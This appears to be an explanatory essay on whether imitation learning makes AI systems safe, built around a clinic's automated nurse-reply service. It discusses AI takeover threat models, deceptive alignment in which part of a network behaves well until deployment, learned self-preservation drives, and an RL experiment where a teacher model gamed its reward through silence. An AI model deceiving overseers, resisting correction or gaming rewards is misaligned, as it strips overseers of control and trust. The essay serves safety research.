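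The Chinese draft and the Californian reminders for minors are meant to limit attachment as well as tell users that they are talking to an AI. A notice is easy to add and enforce, and it prevents a simple deception. However, participants in Ibrahim and colleagues' experiment knew they were talking to a chatbot, and the cues still affected how human they thought it was.

### Whether likeness should be the goal

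Some researchers would rather give up the aim of human-like AI than manage its side effects. In *How Much Like Us Do We Want AIs to Be?*, Dietrich, Fields and colleagues (2024) argue that replicating human intelligence is the wrong goal because there are already plenty of humans. They reject four reasons for pursuing it. The first is to learn how our own minds work, but we would already have to understand them well enough to build one. Curiosity and the wish for company in the universe don't justify creating a being that could suffer, just as boredom doesn't justify having a child. The fourth reason is to have someone do our unpleasant work, but a worker with a truly human psychology would be a slave.

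They propose building systems that make up for human weaknesses. Such a system would have to be a good team player, so they do want it to resemble people in recognising when it cannot solve a problem alone, asking the right person or machine for help, and understanding what its human colleagues are good and bad at.

Their moral objection assumes that the system copies human psychology, including the ability to suffer. If an imitator copies only what nurses write, the mimicry argument gives no reason to think that it suffers. The objection therefore applies much less to a polite reply than to an attempt to build an artificial person, but their practical point applies to both. A service that notices when two drugs interact and passes unclear cases to a nurse may be more useful than one that sounds exactly like a nurse.

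Developers may not be entirely free to choose how human a system appears. Marks and colleagues write that Anthropic trains Claude to be warm and empathetic, but that human-like behaviour is the default and they wouldn't know how to train an assistant without it. Cheng and colleagues' results suggest that developers can at least adjust the tone. They found that model outputs were more human-like than ordinary web text, which they attribute to training after pre-training, and that 500 examples were enough to make the outputs less human-like. A developer can probably remove phrases like "I'm so happy to help!" much more easily than the human-like character that the model learned from human text.

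### Which cues the clinic should use

The specification already tells the engineers to copy the nurses' warm tone and delete their personal remarks. The remaining cues need a decision too.

| Cue | Decision | Reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| A short greeting and kind wording | Keep | "That sounds painful" responds to the patient without claiming a feeling. |
| "I" | Keep | It is natural in "I can't see your test results" and does little harm once the patient knows who is writing. |
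| "I was worried about you", "I know how you feel" | Drop | The patient would take a copied expression for concern. |
| A human name, a photograph or artificial typing delays | Drop | They help the service pass as a person and do nothing for the advice. |
| The recognisable style of one nurse | Drop | Train on the replies of all the nurses who agree, and don't sign with any of their names. |
| "I'm pretty sure" | Replace | "I can't tell without your kidney results" says what is missing. |
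| Automated authorship | Disclose | Put it at the start of every reply, with a way to reach a nurse. |
| Review by a nurse | Disclose | Write "A nurse has checked this reply" only if one has. |

The model may still use some of the dropped expressions because it learned them in pre-training, so the engineers' twenty-message test conversations should include patients who ask "Do you care about me?" or "Are you really a nurse?". The service could answer the first question with "I'm an automated service, so I can't promise you that, but a nurse can call you today."

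The engineers can also measure whether the warm tone makes people less critical. They would give volunteers invented cases and replies that contain an obvious error, such as advice to take a drug the patient has said she is allergic to. Half would see a warm version and half a plain one. If 60% notice the error in the plain version, the engineers would need nearly 400 volunteers per version for an 80% chance of detecting a drop to 50% in the warm one. The clinic should also ask the volunteers who they think wrote the reply. If many still answer "a nurse", the notice is too easy to miss.

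## Judging whether faithful imitation makes a powerful system safe

The clinic's service can harm patients, but it can't do much harm to anyone else. In 2016, MIRI hoped that imitating a trusted person would also make far more capable systems safe. That depends on whether such a system still behaves like people in situations nobody has demonstrated, and on what people would do in those situations.

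Cohen and Hutter (2025) argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that an advanced system trained only to imitate people would very probably not take control of humanity and then cause or allow its extinction. They don't claim that it would be harmless, since people commit fraud and a faithful imitator might too.

Cohen and Hutter argue that no human has gained total control over humanity, and that very few people who did would accept human extinction. A system that took control and let humanity die out would therefore be a poor imitation on both counts, and easy to tell from a person. But an advanced imitator should imitate well, because its training pushes it towards being indistinguishable from people. They conclude that anyone who expects a catastrophe has to give a plausible account of every step leading to it. They contrast imitators with reinforcement learning agents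 that plan far ahead, whose training rewards competence rather than likeness to people. They want regulators to restrict such agents without placing the same burdens on imitators.

The argument holds only if a system that imitates people well overall also does so in the cases that matter most. A good training score doesn't guarantee this. A rare error hardly changes the average penalty, as with the messages hidden in pictures, and an error in a situation absent from the records doesn't change it at all. Cohen and Hutter therefore need the imitator to generalise roughly as a person would, and most of the arguments they answer are reasons it might not.

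### What people would do with more power

History is weak evidence about what people would do with total control, because nobody has ever had the means to obtain it. A million copies of an imitator, each running a thousand times faster than a person, would have options that none of its demonstrators had. Cohen and Hutter's claim that very few people would accept extinction still applies, but it rests on judgement rather than historical evidence. The judgement is reasonable, since accepting extinction would mean accepting the deaths of one's own family and friends. But the claim doesn't rule out tyranny, which far more people might choose.

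The risk from faithful imitation depends heavily on which people, and how many, the system copies. Suppose one person in a thousand would seize power if they could. If each of a million copies imitates a different person chosen at random, about 1,000 will try to seize power and the other 999,000 can oppose them. If all the copies imitate the same person, there is a 99.9% chance that none will try and a 0.1% chance that all will.

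People can also be unsafe without wanting power, because they are in an unfamiliar situation. The online discussion *Just Imitate Humans?* starts from a proposal to record groups of people working at a computer, train a system to act as they do, and run many fast copies to help prevent others from building dangerous AI. The copies would monitor computers, write code and manage one another. A critic asked what would happen when a copy realised what it was. A good imitation of a person can talk about its childhood, but it has to invent whatever the records leave out, and it might later notice that its memories don't fit together. A real person who discovered this might panic, so a faithful copy might too.

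The proposer replied that copies of well-adjusted people would not kill everyone, however strange their situation became. That is probably right for most people, but the records can't confirm it, because nobody recorded at the keyboard ever discovers that they are a program. The imitator has to extrapolate how people would react.

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues are more worried about what imitators pick up from people. They think training on human text plausibly teaches a model human drives such as self-preservation, and that reinforcement learning from human feedback makes the problem worse. Cohen is also an author of this paper, and the two positions are compatible, since a system could resist being switched off without aiming to wipe out humanity. Bengio and colleagues propose training a system to predict what people would do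 without acting as one of them, and putting any planning into separate code that people can inspect.

Even a safe imitator might arrive too late to help. The critic in *Just Imitate Humans?* argued that a safe imitator needs an accurate model of people, including their values, while a system can be dangerous with only a rough one. The proposer thought that a system trying to take over would need much of the same knowledge, because it would have to predict people's strategic reasoning. Neither offered an estimate. Imitators may also be too weak to help if Byrnes is right that an imitator with fixed weights can't keep learning as people do.

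### Whether perfect planning is easier to learn than human planning

Other objections accept that a copy of a person would be safe, but question whether training would produce one. Krueger (2019) argues in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* that because people plan, a flexible model trained on their decisions will probably learn some planning process, but not exactly theirs. For example, a person may plan only a certain distance ahead, while the model learns to plan without that limit. Such a planner might seek power as a means to whatever it was trying to achieve. Krueger was unsure how much this matters and noted that small errors in the imitation might be harmless.

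*Just Imitate Humans?* raises a concern about superhuman planning, which is presumably simpler to describe than human planning. "Achieve X" is a shorter description than "achieve X as a person would, with a person's shortcuts and lapses", so a learner that prefers simple explanations might settle on the shorter one.

Cohen and Hutter answer that the records of human behaviour contradict the perfect-planning explanation. No person has ever taken over the world just to be sure of reaching a goal, so a model that plans this way predicts human behaviour badly. Suppose the perfect-planning explanation is 20 bits shorter than the human one, which under a common simplicity prior makes it about a million times as likely at the start. If it gives each recorded action half the probability that the human explanation does, 20 actions cancel its advantage, and after 100 the odds against it are about 10²⁴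 to one. The learner could keep perfect planning for a few special situations and human planning for the rest, but describing those exceptions would make the explanation longer again.

This is a good reply when the two explanations predict different records. A superhuman planner with its own goal would not write the replies that nurses write, so even the clinic's 10,000 examples would be strong evidence against that explanation. The records are weaker evidence about Krueger's own example, because a nurse who thinks ahead to the end of her shift and one who thinks ten years ahead may give the same advice about a sore throat. An imitator could therefore end up with somewhat wrong limits, which is much less alarming than superhuman planning.

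Krueger called the reply very good but wasn't sure it was decisive, because neural networks are not ideal learners. They might learn to plan in general before they learn the limits of human planning, and be dangerous in between. In behavioural cloning, however, the imitator doesn't act during training, so an intermediate version could do damage only if someone deployed it or if it found a way to stop training from changing it further.

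### Reasoning inside the imitator that serves other ends

An imitator might contain a part with aims of its own even if its overall behaviour looks human. Eliezer Yudkowsky has made two arguments for this, which Cohen and Hutter restate. In the first, from 2008, he argues that a good predictor has to decide what to pay attention to, and that a routine that does this well is in effect pursuing the goal of accurate prediction. Because more resources help with almost any goal, the routine might try to take control of the world to predict better.

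Cohen and Hutter reply that the routine needs some model of what its choices affect. In the simplest model, they affect only the current calculation, which ends once the prediction is made. In a more complicated model, they affect a physical computer on Earth and, through it, everything else. The simple model fits all of the routine's experience, because engineers build computers so that a calculation has no outside effects before it finishes. The complicated model needs extra information, even if an imitator of people already knows about Earth and its computers. To choose between actions, the routine must also know what would happen if it took actions it will never take, and a description of the actual world doesn't include that.

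The reply is convincing for a model that makes each prediction in isolation, but weaker for a system that can search the web or run code while making one. Such a system's choice of what to look up affects other computers, and the system can observe the effect.

In 2023 Yudkowsky argued that a system able to simulate a person reasoning about means and ends must itself be able to reason that way. Cohen and Hutter accept this but point out that such reasoning needs inputs: a goal, a list of possible actions and a model of their effects. Suppose an imitator predicts how a manager would get some computers built, using email and a bank account. It may work out a plan to make the prediction, but it doesn't send any emails. If somebody gives it the manager's job and a real email account, it will send emails, but in pursuit of the manager's goals. Yudkowsky's argument doesn't show what would direct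 its reasoning towards another goal. Further training with rewards could do so, but then the system would no longer be a pure imitator.

The most elaborate argument concerns *deceptive alignment*, which Evan Hubinger and colleagues described in 2019. A deceptively aligned model has its own goal, behaves well during training so that training won't change the goal, and pursues it after deployment. Their examples involved reinforcement learning, so Cohen and Hutter constructed a version for imitators, in which one part of the network has a goal and another works out what a person would do. The part with the goal believes that it runs on a computer on Earth, that training will change it if the network imitates badly, and that its later outputs will affect the world. It therefore passes on the other part's answers until deployment.

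Cohen and Hutter doubt that imitation training would produce these beliefs. Training keeps a part of the network only because it improves the current prediction, which it can do without representing anything beyond the next weight update. This argument is probably more persuasive for imitators in general than for language models, which read a great deal about how developers train and deploy such models. It is unclear, though, whether anything inside a language model would use that knowledge to plan for its own ends.

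Cohen and Hutter also argue that training would wear the scheming part away. During training, that part only approves the other part's answers, which takes no intelligence. Each adjustment pushes the network's parameters towards better imitation, so training should gradually repurpose the idle part. The scheming part has almost no control over those adjustments, because its only real choice is whether to approve. They concede that the argument is not conclusive, because it depends on the network's design. It also doesn't establish how fast the process would be. An idle part barely reduces the imitator's accuracy, so training could end before the part was gone. Researchers have not settled whether anything besides the persona has aims in current models, so nobody can check the argument against a known case.

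Christiano suggested in 2016 that a predictor might give significant weight to the hypothesis that intelligent beings elsewhere are generating its data and planting errors in it to influence our world. Cohen and Hutter answer that these beings would also have to single out our world from all the others, so including them only makes the explanation longer. They say Christiano thinks it possible, but not likely, that his argument is correct for the systems people will actually build.

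In 2022, Gwern Branwen imagined that an imitator might mistake its own recent text for the start of a story about an AI that takes over the world, and continue the story. Cohen and Hutter think this would happen only if someone arranged it, and that a human author couldn't write a plan that would work in reality anyway. Tice and colleagues' results on training text about AI seem to weaken the first point. The second holds as long as the imitator can do only what human authors can.

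### An imitator that asks when it is unsure

Cohen and Hutter's replies make catastrophe less plausible, but they prove nothing about any particular system. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2022) describes an imitator with provable limits on what it can do. It keeps learning after deployment and hands control to the demonstrator when its plausible models of the demonstrator make different predictions.

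The imitator starts with a set of models of the demonstrator and gives each a weight. It updates the weights by Bayes' rule whenever the demonstrator acts. Each decision then has three steps:

1. The imitator ranks the models by weight. It keeps a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it, where α is a small number that the designers choose.
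2. For each possible action, it takes the lowest probability that any of these models gives to that action.
3. It acts with these probabilities. They usually add up to less than one, and with the remaining probability it asks the demonstrator to choose.

Suppose the clinic's service has two plausible models of a nurse. For a message about a cough, one model gives 70% to seeing a doctor, 20% to seeing a pharmacist and 10% to resting at home, while the other gives 60%, 30% and 10%. The lower values for each option are 60%, 20% and 10%, which add up to 90%, so the service asks the nurse the remaining 10% of the time. For a message about a new drug, one model gives the same options 90%, 5% and 5%, and the other gives them 5%, 5% and 90%. The lower values are 5% each, so the service asks the nurse 85% of the time.

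If the true model of the nurse is among those the service keeps, the service acting alone is never more likely to choose an action than she would be. It therefore never does anything she would never do, which is what Christiano found attractive about the copycat. The nurse's own choices when she takes over add to the probability of an action. If she would take the action with probability p, and the service asks her with probability θ, the overall probability is at most p + θp, or (1 + θ)p. Over ten decisions with θ = 0.85, a particular sequence of events could be up to 470 times as likely as with the nurse alone. This factor approaches one as the service asks less often.

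Cohen, Hutter and Nanda prove that questions do become rare. Let w be the initial weight of the true model and |A| the number of possible actions. The true model stays among the plausible ones forever with a probability of at least 1 − α/w. The expected sum of θ³ over all future decisions is at most

|A| × (24/w + 12) / α³.

Because this is finite, the imitator can't go on asking at a constant rate.

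The result is less encouraging with actual numbers. With w = 0.01 and α = 0.0001, the true model stays in the set with at least 99% probability. But with three possible actions, the limit on the sum is about 7 × 10¹⁵. At 100 messages a day, the service could ask about every one for 200 billion years without exceeding it. The limit on harmful events is also loose. As an event becomes less likely under the demonstrator, the limit on its probability under the imitator approaches zero, but only about as fast as one divided by the cube of a logarithm. The limit is therefore most useful for events that the demonstrator would practically never cause.

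In a small simulation, the imitator did far better than these limits. It learned to recommend restaurants to three fussy clients of a travel agency, starting with 531,441 models of the employee it was imitating. Over 32,768 steps it asked the employee about 487 times on average, or for roughly 4% of the recommendations, and no client left in any of 20 runs. The true model of the employee was one of the 531,441, so the task was much easier than imitating a real person.

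The proofs also require the set of models to contain the demonstrator exactly, which Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge is often unrealistic. The designers have to set α well below w, though they don't know w. The proof of the limit on harmful events also assumes that the world responds the same way whether the imitator or the demonstrator chose an action. The clinic breaks this assumption when it labels automated replies, because a patient may describe her symptoms differently to a machine.

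The number of questions and the amount of computation required are another obstacle. In a discussion of the proof, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, a commenter described a case in which each wrong model makes its mistake on a different decision. Each question rules out only one model, so a million models could require about a million questions. Cohen replied that real data would rule out many models at once. If each question eliminated half the remaining models, 20 questions would be enough for a million. Another commenter sketched a method that should need fewer questions if the dangerous models together have little weight compared with the true one. The first commenter thought it quite possible that they outweigh the true model by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰ or more. He also noted that efficient systems usually run one model, while this imitator has to run many for each decision.

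Clinics could try an approximation that takes less computation: the engineers train five versions of the service and pass a message to a nurse whenever the versions disagree about where to send the patient. This should catch some errors, but none of the guarantees apply. If all five versions start from the same pre-trained model, they may share its mistakes and agree on the wrong answer.

Asking the demonstrator also helps only if the demonstrator knows what to do. The imitator sends people the unfamiliar cases, where their own judgement is least reliable. The nurse can look up a new drug's interactions or call a pharmacist, but someone who has to approve an unprecedented decision by a very powerful system may have no reference or expert to consult.

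### Imitation as an anchor for reinforcement learning

The 2026 incidents in which autonomous agents broke into other organisations' computers don't test Cohen and Hutter's claim about pure imitators, because developers had also trained those agents with reinforcement learning. Developers can still use imitation to constrain such systems by penalising them for drifting far from a reference model. This *base policy* is usually the model as it was when it had only learned to imitate. The penalty is generally the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the new policy to the base policy, and it amounts to telling the system not to do anything a trusted person wouldn't do.

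*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) shows why this can fail. The base policy is only a prediction of what the trusted person would do, and in a new situation a careful predictor can't rule much out. Suppose the base policy gives a 1% probability to an action the person would never take. This mistake adds only 0.01 nats to its prediction loss. A system that always takes that action diverges from the base policy by ln 100, or 4.6 nats. That may be well within the system's limit, even though its divergence from the person is infinite.

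Their main theorem shows that the problem is worse for simple behaviour. An ideal predictor considers every computable explanation of the person's behaviour and gives more weight to shorter ones. One of these explanations is "acts like the person until a certain new event happens, then maximises reward". The predictor can't rule this explanation out before the event, because until then it makes the same predictions as the true one. If the added clause takes 100 bits to write, the penalty for switching to maximum reward is at most about 69 nats. The system incurs this penalty only once, however long it runs afterwards. More training data helps only by making simple new events harder to find, and Cohen and colleagues prove that this happens extremely slowly. They compare it with self-driving cars, which keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

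The experiment used a language model, Mixtral-8x7B, to continue a conversation between a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning trained a second system to write the teacher's lines and rewarded it for how positive the student's replies sounded. The researchers limited its total divergence from Mixtral to either 10 or 20 nats per conversation of 256 tokens. With 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the scoring program rated silence as neutral, worth half the maximum reward. The first few empty replies used most of the permitted divergence. After that, silence was the expected pattern, so further empty replies added almost no divergence. With 10 nats, the teacher did the same thing less consistently.

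With an allowance of 10 nats, a system can always do something that the base policy would do once in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one real conversation in 22,000 has a teacher who repeatedly answers remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. The trained teacher had probably moved much further from real people than from the model of them. In longer conversations with the same total allowance, the 20-nat teacher was silent for a larger share of its turns. Developers who look only at the divergence per token could miss this, since 20 nats spread over 256 tokens is less than 0.1 nats per token.

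GPT-3.5 rated the original model's conversations above the 20-nat teacher's in 89% of comparisons and above the 10-nat teacher's in 85%. These results come from one base model and seven training runs, one of which the researchers discarded because it had learned too little. They also don't test whether nearly optimal behaviour is simple in general, as the theorem requires, because silence is simple for reasons unrelated to its reward.

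Cohen and colleagues propose using the imitator that asks as the anchor, which they describe as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do". If the anchor never gives an action a higher probability than the person does, the system's divergence from the anchor is at least as large as its divergence from the person, so limiting the first also limits the second. In the earlier example, if even one plausible model rules out the forbidden act, the anchor gives that act zero probability. A system with any chance of taking the act would then exceed every finite limit on divergence from the anchor.

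This anchor relies on the same assumptions as the imitator it comes from and has the same drawbacks, and the researchers don't know how to approximate it for a language model. They hesitate to recommend using a handful of separately trained models where a catastrophe is possible, unless there is good reason to think those models cover all the important possibilities. The anchor also limits the system to what a person might do, so it can't cure a disease by a method no person would try, just as Christiano's robot couldn't stack blocks slowly.

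Even a perfect model of the demonstrators wouldn't make the usual penalty safe for every purpose. Suppose the clinic rewards its service for high ratings from patients, and patients like to hear that they are probably fine. If nurses say this to 5% of patients with chest pain, a service that says it to all of them diverges from the nurses by only 3 nats per reply. The engineers would have to retest the service on the doctor's emergencies after this training, and leave patients' ratings out of the reward for any message that might be urgent.
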